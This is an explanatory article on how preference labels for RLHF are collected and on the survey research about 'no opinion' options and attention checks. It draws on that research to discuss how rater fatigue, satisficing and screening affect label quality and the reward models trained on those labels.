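# Opt-out options and attention checks for people who rate AI outputs

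## How surveys and preference labelling collect judgements, and how they go wrong

Preference labelling is a way of collecting human judgements to train and test language models. A developer shows a paid rater (also called an annotator or labeller) a request to a model and two or more answers to it. The rater records which answer is better, and this record is called a preference label. Developers collect many of these labels and use them to train a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

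Raters get tired and meet questions they cannot judge, and some click without reading. One possible remedy is an opt-out, which is any permitted way of not giving a substantive answer. Another is an attention check, an item inserted to find out whether a person is reading and following the questions. Survey researchers have studied both for decades, on people answering questions about their own lives and opinions. How far their findings apply to raters depends on how closely a rater's job resembles answering a survey.

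### From the rater's screen to the trained model

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the rating process behind a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. Raters read a prompt and two responses, and scored each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then compared the responses by choosing one of seven options. Six were for one response being slightly better, better or much better than the other, and the seventh was for neither response being valid. Raters also wrote a justification. Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option to discourage fence-sitting and make raters look for small differences. Raters could still skip a task they felt unable to rate. The vendor, Scale AI, gave each task to between three and five people.

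Much of this detail usually disappears before training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that even developers who collect ratings on an eight-point scale have reduced them to a binary signal, A or B. It also points out that the winning answer may be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other one. Throwing away the strength of a preference may be wasteful. When Wang and colleagues gave strong preferences more weight in training, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 91.5% to 92.7%.

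The labels train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, a score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. P depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made.

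The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The language model then wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If raters' mistakes follow a pattern, the reward model can learn it and apply it to prompts no rater saw.

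### How people answer questions, and how they cut corners

Survey methodologists divide answering a question into four steps, which *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) describes for a machine-learning audience. In comprehension, people work out what the question and the response options mean. In retrieval, they search their memory for relevant information. In integration, they combine that information into an answer, and in mapping, they fit the answer to one of the choices offered. People can go back a step, and errors can occur at any step.

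A preference task makes the same demands in different proportions. Most of the material is on the screen, so retrieval matters less, except when the rater has to know whether a claim is true. Integration matters more, because the rater may have to weigh one answer's accuracy against the other's clarity. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, tracked raters' mouse movements and found that they re-read a response in roughly half of all trials, most often the one they ended up choosing. They rarely went back to the prompt, but the mouse movements alone don't show whether they had understood it the first time or whether some of them judged the answers without checking them against the request.

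Doing all four steps properly is tiring, and many people take shortcuts. Jon Krosnick (1991) developed the theory of this behaviour, called satisficing, in which people give an acceptable answer with little thought instead of the best answer they could give. A satisficer may take the first reasonable option and stop reading. Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which respondents did not read every option in a list, and other work in which shortcuts became more common as questionnaires grew longer. In straightlining, a more extreme form, the respondent picks the same position, such as the leftmost button, in every row of a grid. Some people learn to answer "no" because "yes" brings follow-up questions.

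People can also answer carefully when they have no opinion to report. Philip Converse (1964) found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. He concluded that many of them had no stable opinion to measure. An answer from someone who has no real opinion on the question is called a non-attitude. Krosnick's work suggests that people give such answers because they want to be cooperative or do not want to look ignorant.

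Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this to RLHF in *Position*, which has the same short title as the paper by Eckman and her co-authors. They do not claim that every preference label resembles Converse's political answers. Choosing between two concrete texts is often easier than taking a view on an abstract policy, and raters probably have a real preference when one answer is plainly better. The risk is greater that raters will form a preference on the spot, from whatever seems salient, when they judge political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support. Such a preference carries some information but may change if the wording changes.

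Attention checks address satisficing, where people could have answered well but did not make the effort, while opt-outs address non-attitudes, where people have no answer to give. Satisficers can also use an opt-out to avoid the effort of answering, which is why survey researchers argued for years over whether to offer "no opinion" at all.

### Where labelling and surveys part company

On the screen the two can look identical, a prompt with a row of buttons. Eckman and colleagues list four differences underneath.

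A survey asks many different questions, while a labelling job presents similar items over and over. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter suggest in their course slides, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2026), that this repetition can make labelling even more prone to fatigue and satisficing than a survey. That is plausible, though practice could also make raters better at the work.

A survey ends after a set number of questions, but people who rate AI outputs often continue until they choose to stop, so they can opt out by leaving even if the task has no opt-out option. However, raters who are paid per item have a reason to stay and rush when they get bored.

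Survey questions are mostly about the respondent, while labelling tasks are mostly about an object, such as a photo, a post or a model's answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) formalises this difference. In the classical survey model, an observed answer is the person's true value plus an error, whereas in labelling the true value belongs to the item. Removing a survey respondent therefore loses that person's opinion permanently, but another rater can supply a missing label if the question has a factual answer, such as whether an image contains a bicycle. Preference labels share features of both, since "which answer is more helpful?" is partly about the answers and partly about the person reading them. The paper therefore extends its model to cases where each rater has their own true label.

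The last difference is the goal. A pollster wants to estimate a share of the population, such as adults without health insurance, while a developer wants to predict labels for unlabelled items. The labels on any single item do not have to mirror public opinion, but Eckman and colleagues argue that the labels as a whole should still represent the population's views.

Chew and colleagues also divide labelling error into item difficulty, the rater's stable habits, and momentary lapses from tiredness or distraction. An opt-out mainly addresses item difficulty. Attention checks address habits and lapses, but they work better for habits because a rater who passes a check may still be distracted later.

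### Opt-outs and screening

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) divides annotation projects into four stages: designing the task, managing raters and collecting labels, assessing quality, and improving or adjudicating the results. The organiser decides whether to offer an opt-out when designing the task. Screening comes later, while raters work or after they have finished, and the organiser decides what to discard.

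Raters can opt out by skipping an item, choosing "don't know" or leaving the task altogether. A skipped item leaves a gap, while "don't know" records that someone looked and could not decide. A tie differs from opting out because it is a judgement that two answers are equally good. Christiano and colleagues, whose raters compared short video clips of simulated robots and games, treated the two differently. They kept pairs that raters marked as equally good, with half the weight on each clip, and dropped pairs that raters could not compare. Every form of opting out risks selection bias, a distortion that arises when the missing answers differ systematically from those that remain. For example, if raters skip the hardest prompts, the reward model gets the least guidance on the prompts where it may need the most.

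Screening comes in four main kinds:

- An instructed check tells the person which answer to select, as in "Choose yellow below". Eckman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had not seen these in labelling tasks.
- A known-answer question, also called a gold or golden question, looks like an ordinary item, but the organiser already knows the correct answer.
- Response time exposes people who answer faster than they could have read. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), where raters from the platform Prolific compared answers that might leak private information, the page showed a warning when someone saved an item after less than 90 seconds. The rater could dismiss it.
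- Repeated items show whether a person gives the same answer twice. The organiser can swap the positions of the two answers on the second showing to catch people who choose by position.

Instructed checks, known-answer questions and repeated questions detect different problems. Somebody who reads every word but has poor judgement will pass an instructed check and may fail a known-answer question. A careful reader with no settled opinion may pass both and still give a different answer when a question is repeated.

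### What "data quality" can mean

Claims that a measure improves data quality are hard to compare, because the phrase covers at least five things.

Accuracy is how well a label matches the correct answer, but preference questions often have no correct answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Humans Help LLMs* that two raters may legitimately want different things, so a surprising label does not prove that the rater was careless.

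Consistency, or test-retest reliability, is a lower standard, requiring only that the same person give the same answer again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated earlier comparisons after three days with their old choices hidden. They picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is more than ten percentage points either way, but the result is still far from perfect. "Slightly better" judgements were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

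Agreement between raters is easy to measure but perhaps also easy to misread. The raters who produced OpenAI's training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls quite high for such a complex task. Wang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for their raw preferences and rose to 0.843 once they kept only the three most similar labels per task and dropped the tasks where even those were far apart. Some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, but filtering out disagreement raises agreement whatever caused the disagreement, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the remaining labels are more accurate.

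Representativeness concerns whose judgements are in the data. Screening can make the data less representative, even while improving it in every other way, if some groups fail more often than others, such as older people or people reading in a second language.

The developer is paying for the performance of the trained model, but that performance is a poor guide to any one rater's work. As Liu and colleagues point out, it is known only late and reflects the work of many people.

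These measures can contradict each other. Two raters who always click the left-hand answer agree with each other perfectly, and each makes the same choice when shown the same screen again, but their labels contain no information about the answers.

### What inattention does to the labels

A simple model shows how much harm careless answering can do. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat attention as a switch. With probability θ the rater attends to an item, and then chooses answer A with probability p, the rate at which attentive people prefer it. Otherwise the rater picks at random. The chance of choosing A is therefore

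θp + (1 − θ)/2

Suppose attentive raters prefer A 80% of the time, and a rater attends to 70% of items and answers the rest at random. The chance that this rater picks A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3/2 = 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. Random answering multiplies the distance from an even split by the share of items the rater attends to, here reducing it from 0.30 to 0.21. This shrinks the majority but cannot reverse it. In Bradley-Terry terms, the gap between the two scores falls from about 1.39 to about 0.90. The developer can make up for this by buying more labels, but needs at least slightly more than twice as many to be equally confident about which answer is ahead. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers in their own training in 2017 by assuming a 10% chance that any response was random.

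Attention varies by degree rather than being simply on or off. Liu, Cai and colleagues offer a second version in which low effort shrinks every score gap, so a half-hearted rater still gets obvious comparisons mostly right but makes more mistakes on close ones. Both versions assume that carelessness doesn't bias raters toward any particular kind of answer.

That assumption fails when inattentive raters choose by habit instead of at random. Suppose answer A is slightly worse than its rival, so attentive raters choose it 40% of the time, and θ is still 0.7. If inattentive raters pick at random, A gets 0.28 + 0.15 = 43% of the choices and loses, as it should. If they always choose the first option and A is always listed first, A gets 0.28 + 0.30 = 58% and wins. Collecting more labels does not correct this error and makes the wrong result look more certain.

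Shuffling the order helps a great deal. If A appears first in half the showings and second in the other half, its average falls back to 43%, the same as under random answering, so the bias only dilutes the real preference. The evidence suggests that position habits among human judges are modest. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used data with shuffled positions and found that people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time. People who favour the first position and people who favour the second could cancel out in that total, but *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, tested for position bias more directly. It repeated 10% of comparisons with the options flipped, and human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues, however, found that raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response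 1 in 36.5%. They could not tell whether raters favoured what they had read last or stronger models had written Response 2 more often.

Shuffling the answers' positions on the screen does not remove biases toward features of the answers themselves. A hurried rater may choose the longer answer, or the one with the better opening sentence, and Lambert lists both among the known biases of preference data. Because these features are also part of the reward model's input, it can learn to give them higher scores.

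## Offering "no opinion" in household surveys

Extra labels and shuffled positions help against careless answers, but not when a person reads carefully and still has no view to report. The obvious remedy is to offer a "no opinion" option. To test it, survey researchers ask a random part of their sample a question with the option and ask everyone else the same question without it. Researchers agree that more people decline to answer when they see the option, but they disagree about who these people are and whether the remaining answers are any better.

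### Two explanations

Converse's work on non-attitudes suggests that a question offering only "favour" and "oppose" implies that everybody ought to have a view, so people who have none pick a side more or less at random. A no-opinion option should improve the data by removing that pressure and, with it, the random answers. Krosnick (2002), in *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys*, points out that this assumes people know whether they hold an opinion and that those who say they have none are right.

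Krosnick favours satisficing as an explanation. People have to work out many of their opinions when asked. Someone asked about a tax to prevent oil spills may have feelings about taxes and about the sea but never have put them together. Doing so takes effort, and "no opinion" is a respectable way to avoid it. If the option is missing, many of these people will make the effort and report a real view, so offering the option loses good answers.

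For a long time the main evidence could not decide between the two. Krosnick's review finds that people with less schooling, less knowledge of a topic and less interest in it choose "no opinion" most often. That is what one would expect if they had no views. It is also what one would expect if they found it harder, or less worthwhile, to work their views out. Some other observations separate the explanations better:

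| What to look at | If the option removes empty answers | If the option lets people avoid work |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the option late in a long questionnaire | No higher than early on | Higher, as people tire |
| Consistency over time when the option is missing | Lower | About the same |
| Reaction to a change in the question when the option is missing | Weaker | About the same |
| Later behaviour of people who first say "no opinion" and then answer | Unrelated to their answers | In line with their answers |

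### Nine experiments in three surveys

*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) reports nine experiments in three household surveys, which tested whether people choose "no opinion" because they lack an opinion or because they want to avoid the effort of answering. The experiments randomly varied which respondents were offered the option. The least educated respondents were the most drawn to it, which does little to distinguish the two explanations. But people also chose it more often on later questions, and those who put little effort into answering chose it more than others. Unless the later questions were harder, tiredness is a likelier reason for the increase than a lack of opinions.

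Respondents also chose the option more often when they answered secretly than when they answered aloud. People may make less effort when nobody is listening, or they may find it easier to admit ignorance, which would fit the non-attitude explanation just as well. But Krosnick's review includes three older studies that found more "no opinion" answers when people had to speak to an interviewer or put their name on the form. He suspects that those people were hiding unflattering views.

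The more telling results concern the quality of the answers, which the researchers measured in two ways. One was consistency over time. Suppose people with real opinions give the same answer twice with probability c, and a share q of the sample has no opinion and flips a coin between two choices. Coin-flippers match their own earlier answer half the time, so the overall share of matching answers is

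(1 − q)c + q/2

If c is 90% and q is 20%, the share is 82%. A no-opinion option that removed all the coin-flippers, and nobody else, would raise it to 90%. Krosnick and Matthew Berent, who is also an author of the 2002 paper, ran one such comparison, described in Krosnick's review. They asked people about their attitudes twice, two months apart, and leaving out the option did not significantly change how consistent the answers were. Two other experiments in the review, one on attitudes and one on factual matters, also found that the option did not make answers more reliable.

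The other measure was whether answers responded to a change in the question. In the experiment that Krosnick's review describes, researchers told people about a programme to prevent oil spills and asked whether they would pay a certain amount in extra taxes for it, varying the amount from person to person. Support should fall as the price rises, but by less if some people answer at random. For example, if 70% of people with opinions say yes at a low price and 40% at a high one, the gap is 30 points, but it would shrink to 24 if 20% of the sample answered by coin flip. In the experiment, support fell as the price rose, and people without a no-opinion option were just as sensitive to the price as people who had one. This is a better test than consistency, because somebody who says yes to everything is perfectly consistent but ignores the price.

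Krosnick and colleagues conclude that no-opinion options may not improve data and may prevent researchers from measuring some meaningful opinions. The strength of a finding of "no difference" depends on how many people the option would have removed. With 500 people in each group, a drop in consistency from 90% to 82% would stand out. If only 5% of the sample answered at random, consistency would drop to 88%, and sampling error could easily hide the difference. The experiments therefore make it unlikely that the option was removing a large number of random answers, but they are much weaker evidence against it removing a small number.

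Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg (1993) ran a more direct test by questioning the same people with and without the option. According to Krosnick's review, they asked three questions about building nuclear power plants, and only the first offered "no opinion". On that question 15% of respondents chose it, while only 3% and 4% gave no answer to the later two. Most of the people who had chosen "no opinion" therefore went on to give an opinion, and their answers to the two later questions correlated at 0.41. Random answers would give a correlation near zero, and the other respondents' answers correlated at 0.82. The answers of people who had first chosen "no opinion" also matched their vote in a referendum on nuclear power 76% of the time, compared with 94% for everyone else.

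These people had opinions, but weaker ones than other respondents. Whether to press them for an answer depends on how the answers will be used. In Ohio election polls covered by the same review, predictions were more accurate when pollsters counted undecided voters as supporting the candidate they said they leaned towards.

### Schuman and Presser's case for the option

The option looks much better on questions about which hardly anyone could have a view. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people about two proposed laws that few, if any, of them would have heard of. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that 30% gave an opinion anyway, but 10% or fewer did when the question included an explicit "no opinion" option. Some of the 30% may have worked out from the wording what the law would do and judged that, which is a view of a sort. A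 researcher probably loses little by dropping the rest.

Schuman and Presser also tested a stronger version, the full filter, in which the interviewer first asks "Do you have an opinion on...?". Kalton and Schuman put the typical rise in "don't know" answers at around 20 to 25 percentage points. George Bishop and colleagues found a much smaller rise on a very familiar topic and a much larger rise on an unfamiliar one, as expected if the filter catches people who know nothing about the subject. The effect also seems to last. In 1974 and again in 1982, researchers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American households, added a "don't know" alternative to a question about how courts treat criminals. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) found that the 1974 effects generally recurred.

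But Schuman and Presser found little improvement in the answers that remained. Once they set the "don't know" answers aside, the split of opinion was in most cases about the same with the filter as without it. In *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (1977), they had likewise found that no-opinion wording mainly changed overall percentages, with a limited interaction with education. Random answers weaken the link between one opinion and another, so a filter that removes them should make the link stronger. According to Krosnick's review, such links changed significantly only three times in more than 20 of their experiments, twice getting stronger and once getting weaker.

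How often people choose "no opinion" may depend more on the question than on the people who choose it. In a 1952 study that Krosnick cites, Dodd and Svalastoga compared the share of people with no opinion on each item with how consistently everyone else answered it over time, and found a correlation of −0.91. Items with more "no opinion" responses also got less consistent answers from everyone else, so a high rate of "no opinion" suggests a problem with the whole item.

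Krosnick argues that the vast majority of "no opinion" answers do not come from people who completely lack an attitude, but his own evidence is more mixed. In two surveys, people could say that they had no opinion, that they were unsure or it depended, or that they had an opinion but did not know how to express it. Plain "no opinion" made up 61% of these answers in one survey and 53% in the other. Krosnick could fairly reply that people who have not searched their memory will also say they have no opinion, so these figures cannot settle the question either way.

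A large minority in those surveys were torn or hesitant, and other people decline because of problems that a better question would fix. In a study of opinions on energy, interviewers noted that 55% of the "no opinion" answers came from people who had not understood the question. The filter itself can also discourage people. Hippler and Schwarz (1989) found in *No Opinion Filters* that respondents took a strongly worded filter as a sign that longer and harder questions would follow. In another experiment in Krosnick's review, people who had been offered no-opinion options early in a questionnaire gave more tentative answers to later questions without one.

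The evidence supports offering "no opinion" when a subject is so obscure that many people cannot have a view on it. When most people could form a view with a little effort, offering the option probably does more harm than good.

### Asking people to reconsider

An organiser can also let people skip a question but first ask them to reconsider. Ghassim (2025), in *The Effects of Interactive Requests on the Quantity and Quality of Survey Responses*, tested this in 2021 with 32,319 people, about 3,100 in each of ten countries, including Canada, Egypt, Indonesia and Kenya. They came from opt-in panels, which people join online to take surveys, so they were not random samples of households. They answered six questions, which ranged from how much world politics interested them to where the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has its headquarters. A random half saw a request to answer whenever they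 tried to leave a question blank, and had to confirm if they still wanted to skip it. Separately, about half of each group had a "don't know" option, which did not trigger the request.

Ghassim suggests several ways such a request could work. It may remind people of a question they overlooked, persuade them that the researchers care about the answer, or make them feel watched. It may also make skipping slower than answering, in which case a satisficer who wants to finish will click on any answer.

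Few people declined to answer even without the request. The median rate across questions, counting both skips and "don't know", was 2.7%. The request lowered the rate by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points on four of the six questions, or about a fifth of the missing answers. Among people who had no "don't know" option, it prevented 10% to 47% of skips, depending on the question. An earlier Dutch survey that Ghassim cites also found that follow-ups work best when people can skip but do not see an explicit "don't know". The results were most consistent in Hungary, Indonesia and Kenya, while in Australia and Egypt no effect was statistically significant in the full sample.

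Ghassim reports no loss of quality, but only the IMF question had a correct answer to check against. The share of correct answers to it did not change significantly, but that test had little chance of detecting a drop in quality. Where the request worked, it added fewer than one answer per hundred respondents. If it did the same on the IMF question and every added answer was wrong, the share correct would still fall by less than a percentage point, while the margin of error for a difference between two groups of about 16,000 can be as large as 1.1 points. The request recovers some answers, but it is still unclear whether they are as good as the rest.

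### What raters do that respondents do not

None of these researchers paid people by the item. A survey respondent loses nothing by choosing "no opinion", but a rater might, depending on the contract. If a skipped comparison pays nothing, a rater earns more by guessing than by skipping honestly, but if it pays the full rate, the rater can earn the same money with less effort by skipping. The nearest evidence in Krosnick's review concerns small gifts, which are very different from a wage per comparison. People who received money or a pen for filling in a mail questionnaire gave more "no opinion" answers than people who received nothing, though a later study reversed the effect by stressing how small the gift was.

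No one in these experiments had to answer hundreds of similar items, either. Respondents chose "no opinion" more often towards the end of a survey, which suggests that tired raters would skip more too, but not how quickly their skipping would increase over a working day.

The questions were also about people's own attitudes, not about text. People pressed for a view on taxes and oil spills may give a real one, because they already hold the beliefs behind it. But a rater who has to choose between two programs in a language they cannot read will guess, or prefer the tidier layout. That rater is like the people Schuman and Presser asked about obscure laws. A rater comparing two short, plain answers to an everyday question is closer to Krosnick's respondents, who could reach a judgement if they made the effort.

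The household surveys cannot show how an opt-out affects preference labelling, but a developer could test this with a version of the oil-spill experiment. The developer would plant errors of different sizes in one of two answers and check whether raters without an opt-out react to them as strongly as raters who have one.

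## Removing inattentive respondents from online surveys

A "no opinion" option only helps people who have read the question. Interviewers who read questions aloud can be fairly sure that respondents have heard them, but people who answer online can click through a page without reading it. Survey researchers therefore insert attention checks and often discard everyone who fails. This removes many careless answers, but it also removes some careful ones and changes the makeup of the sample.

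### A question with instructions to ignore it

Daniel Oppenheimer, Tom Meyvis and Nicolas Davidenko introduced the instructional manipulation check in 2009. It looks like an ordinary survey question with a block of instructions above it. The instructions tell readers to ignore the question and do something unusual, such as clicking on the title of the page. People who skip the instructions answer the question as usual.

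An instructed check, such as "Choose yellow below", is easier to pass by luck than an instructional manipulation check that asks people to click on the page title. Someone who picks one of five options at random will pass the instructed check one time in five, but hardly anyone clicks on a page title by accident. However, failing an instructional manipulation check does not prove that a person's other answers are bad. Maniaci and Rogge (2014) object that people often skip instructions they feel they don't need.

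Oppenheimer and his co-authors found that excluding people who failed an attention check increased the statistical power of their experiments, the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose an experiment gives two groups different texts, and the difference between the texts changes readers' answers by 10 percentage points. If only 60% of people read their text, the full sample shows a difference of 6 points. Dropping the other 40% restores the 10 points but shrinks the sample, so the margin of error grows by a factor of 1/√0.6, or about 1.29. The measured effect grows by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so it becomes about 1.29 times as large relative to its margin of error.

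The gain is much smaller when most people are attentive. If 90% read the text, a perfect check improves the ratio by only about 5%. A check that wrongly failed one attentive person in ten would cancel that improvement.

### How careless answers distort estimates

Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues used instructed checks in an online survey about politics (*Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents*, 2019). Many respondents failed, especially young and less educated people. Those who failed finished the survey faster and made less consistent choices. They were also more likely to report having no attitude, either to avoid work or because they had no opinion to give. Ignoring the difference in attention gave a biased picture of political attitudes and behaviour.

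Alvarez and colleagues found bias in ordinary questions and in list experiments, which researchers use to study things people may not want to admit. In a list experiment, half the sample sees, for example, four harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. The other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one. If the average count is 0.1 higher in the second group, the sensitive statement is true of about 10% of people.

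Suppose that 20% of respondents pick a number at random. They average 2 on the list of four and 2.5 on the list of five, a difference of 0.5, as if the sensitive statement were true of half of them. The survey's estimate becomes 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, nearly double the true figure. Random answers only shrink the majority in a choice between two options, but here they make a rare behaviour look more common than it is.

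### How many careful people a check removes

Suppose that 150 of 1,000 respondents are careless. A check catches 70% of the careless people and wrongly fails 10% of the attentive ones.

| | Careless | Attentive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Fail | 105 | 85 | 190 |
| Remain | 45 | 765 | 810 |

The careless share falls from 15% to 5.6%, at the price of 85 attentive people, who make up 45% of those removed.

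Whether screening is worthwhile depends on which 85 attentive people it removes. Suppose 80% of attentive people support some policy, while careless people choose yes or no at random. The unscreened survey puts support at 75.5%. If the 85 hold the same views as other attentive people, screening raises the estimate to 78.3%, much closer to the true figure. If only half of the 85 support the policy, the estimate becomes 81.5%, which is too high instead of too low, and the researcher can't easily detect the error.

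The check also removes more attentive people for each careless one as carelessness becomes rarer. If only 1% of the sample were careless, the same check would remove 99 attentive people and 7 careless ones.

Attentive people fail attention checks for several reasons. Some overthink the item, or treat an impossible statement as a joke and agree with it. Others deliberately ignore the instruction. Silber and colleagues (2022) found that a small but not negligible share of respondents did this, and that more complied when the researchers explained why the check was there.

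### Who fails

Most research on who fails attention checks uses opt-in panels and student samples, and its results conflict. In *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, Rettig and Blom used a better sample, a German panel recruited from a random sample of the population, although its cumulative response rate was only 12%. In November 2018 they asked 4,026 members how they would vote in a hypothetical referendum on Germany leaving the European Union. Above the question, they instructed members to click on the survey's logo in the corner of the page instead of answering.

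Rettig and Blom randomly varied the length of the text from 58 to 347 words. The instruction stood alone in the shortest version and came near the end in the others. The share of people who clicked on the logo fell with every increase in length:

| Text above the question | Passed |
|---|---|
| Instruction only | 79.4% |
| One paragraph | 64.9% |
| Two paragraphs | 57.5% |
| Four paragraphs | 41.1% |

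Some groups passed more often than others. Rettig and Blom compare the groups' odds of passing, meaning the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. With other characteristics held constant, people aged 49 to 58 had 2.6 times the odds of those under 29, and university graduates had 2.1 times the odds of people with the least schooling. If someone with the least schooling had a 50% chance of passing, an otherwise similar graduate would have a chance of about 68%. Women had 1.4 times the odds of men, and new panel members had 1.6 times the odds of people who had belonged for four to six years. Surprisingly, smartphone users had 1.5 times the odds of people on computers or tablets. Longer texts did not widen the gaps between groups.

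The next table compares the full sample with two smaller ones, one excluding people who failed the check and the other excluding people who spent less than 0.3 seconds per word on the page.

| Group | Full sample | After the attention check | After the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 29 | 13.3% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Women | 48.2% | 51.6% | 49.8% |
| Least schooling | 15.5% | 13.2% | 15.2% |
| University graduates | 33.2% | 35.8% | 33.1% |
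| New panel members | 43.9% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Smartphone users | 21.7% | 23.4% | 23.2% |

These shifts are modest, considering that the check excluded 39% of the sample. Researchers can correct the age, sex and education figures by weighting, which means counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. But the young people who passed the check may hold different views from those who failed, and weighting cannot correct for that difference.

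The time limit seems fairer across education levels than the attention check only because two kinds of mistake offset each other. Graduates passed the check more often but read faster, so the limit excluded many who had read the text. Graduates made up 43.8% of the people who passed the check but were too fast for the limit. People with little schooling were more likely to skip the text yet stay on the page long enough to look attentive. The two methods classified 17% of respondents differently.

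A failed check in this experiment does not always mean a bad answer. Rettig and Blom acknowledge that someone with a firm view on EU membership could skip four paragraphs of background and still report that view accurately.

### Checks that come after an experimental treatment

Experiments depend on random assignment to make the groups similar at the start, so that later differences between them come from the treatment. Excluding people who fail an attention check can undo this similarity if the check comes after the treatment and the treatment affects who passes. Olbrich (2024), in *Essays on deliberate errors in surveys*, cites Aronow and colleagues (2019) and Montgomery and colleagues (2018) on this problem.

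Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to read either a short text or a long one, and neither text changes anyone's opinion. Half of each group cares about the topic. Of these people, 70% support a policy, compared with 40% of the rest, so support is 55% in both groups.

Respondents take an attention check after reading the text. Everyone who read the short text passes, as does everyone interested in the topic. Of the 250 uninterested people who got the long text, half lose patience and fail. Excluding them leaves 250 interested people, 175 of whom support the policy, and 125 uninterested people, 50 of whom support it. Support in the long-text group is now 225 out of 375, or 60%. The researchers would report that the long text raised support by 5 points, although it changed nobody's opinion and only made some people fail the check. A larger sample would not help, because it would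 have the same imbalance.

Measuring attention before the treatment ensures that the treatment cannot affect who passes the check. Kane and colleagues (2023) suggest giving respondents a practice text with questions about it before the real experiment. Researchers can then compare attentive people across the two groups, although the result applies only to people who pay attention. They can also keep everyone, but inattentive respondents will dilute the estimated effect.

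A developer who tests an opt-out on raters could make the same mistake. If a skip button makes the work less tiring, raters who have one may pass more of the later checks. If the developer then compared only the raters who passed, the groups with and without the button would contain different kinds of people, and any difference in their labels might not come from the button.

### People who pass and still give bad answers

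The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared opt-in panels with panels recruited from a random sample of home addresses. It looked for "bogus" respondents, who showed signs such as giving irrelevant answers to open questions, saying they lived outside the United States, or approving of everything they were asked about. Pew found that about 1% of respondents in the address-recruited panels were bogus, compared with 6% in the two opt-in panels that it later surveyed again.

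Of the people who approved of everything, 93% passed the attention check. The positive answers came first in each list, so these people might have been clicking on the top answer each time. Pew tested this in December 2019 by surveying more than 10,000 new people from each of the two panels and showing a random half of them the negative answers first. Just as many people approved of everything when the negative answers came first. In the original survey, those who approved of everything did not always choose the top answer either: when asked about Vladimir Putin, 55% of them chose "mostly favorable", the second option, and the rest chose "very favorable".

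Pew's explanation is that opt-in panels mainly serve market research, where respondents may assume that the sponsor wants approval. These respondents read the questions closely enough to pick the positive answer and pass an attention check. They also skew results towards approval. In one panel, removing bogus respondents lowered the share with a favourable view of Putin from 20% to 16%.

An attention check and a check for speeding together caught only 24% of bogus respondents. If the check in the example of 1,000 people had caught 24% of the 150 instead of 70%, 114 of them would have remained in a sample of 879. Their share would have dropped only from 15% to 13%, and the check would still have removed 85 good respondents.

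Pew also used the second survey to see whether an opt-out would help. The opt-in respondents had originally been unable to skip questions, and forcing people to answer might have made some of them careless. When Pew let people skip, the bogus share fell from 6% to 3% in one panel but rose from 6% to 8% in the other. Pew compared different people at different times rather than randomising who could skip. Both panels also got respondents from many of the same outside companies, and Pew suspects that changes in the mix of companies mattered more than skipping did. The results don't suggest that an opt-out alone would have fixed the opt-in panels.

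Some careless respondents also get through in better surveys. Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, studied the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey run by the pollster YouGov. YouGov had already removed people who answered too quickly, skipped too much, gave the same answer too often or wrote nonsense. Blatte and Schaffner looked for remaining respondents who supported two opposite policies, such as always allowing abortion and making it illegal in all circumstances. Depending on the year, 4% to 6% of respondents contradicted themselves on a given pair of questions. About 2% did so on both abortion and policing, and these respondents finished faster and were more likely to give the same answer to every question in a grid.

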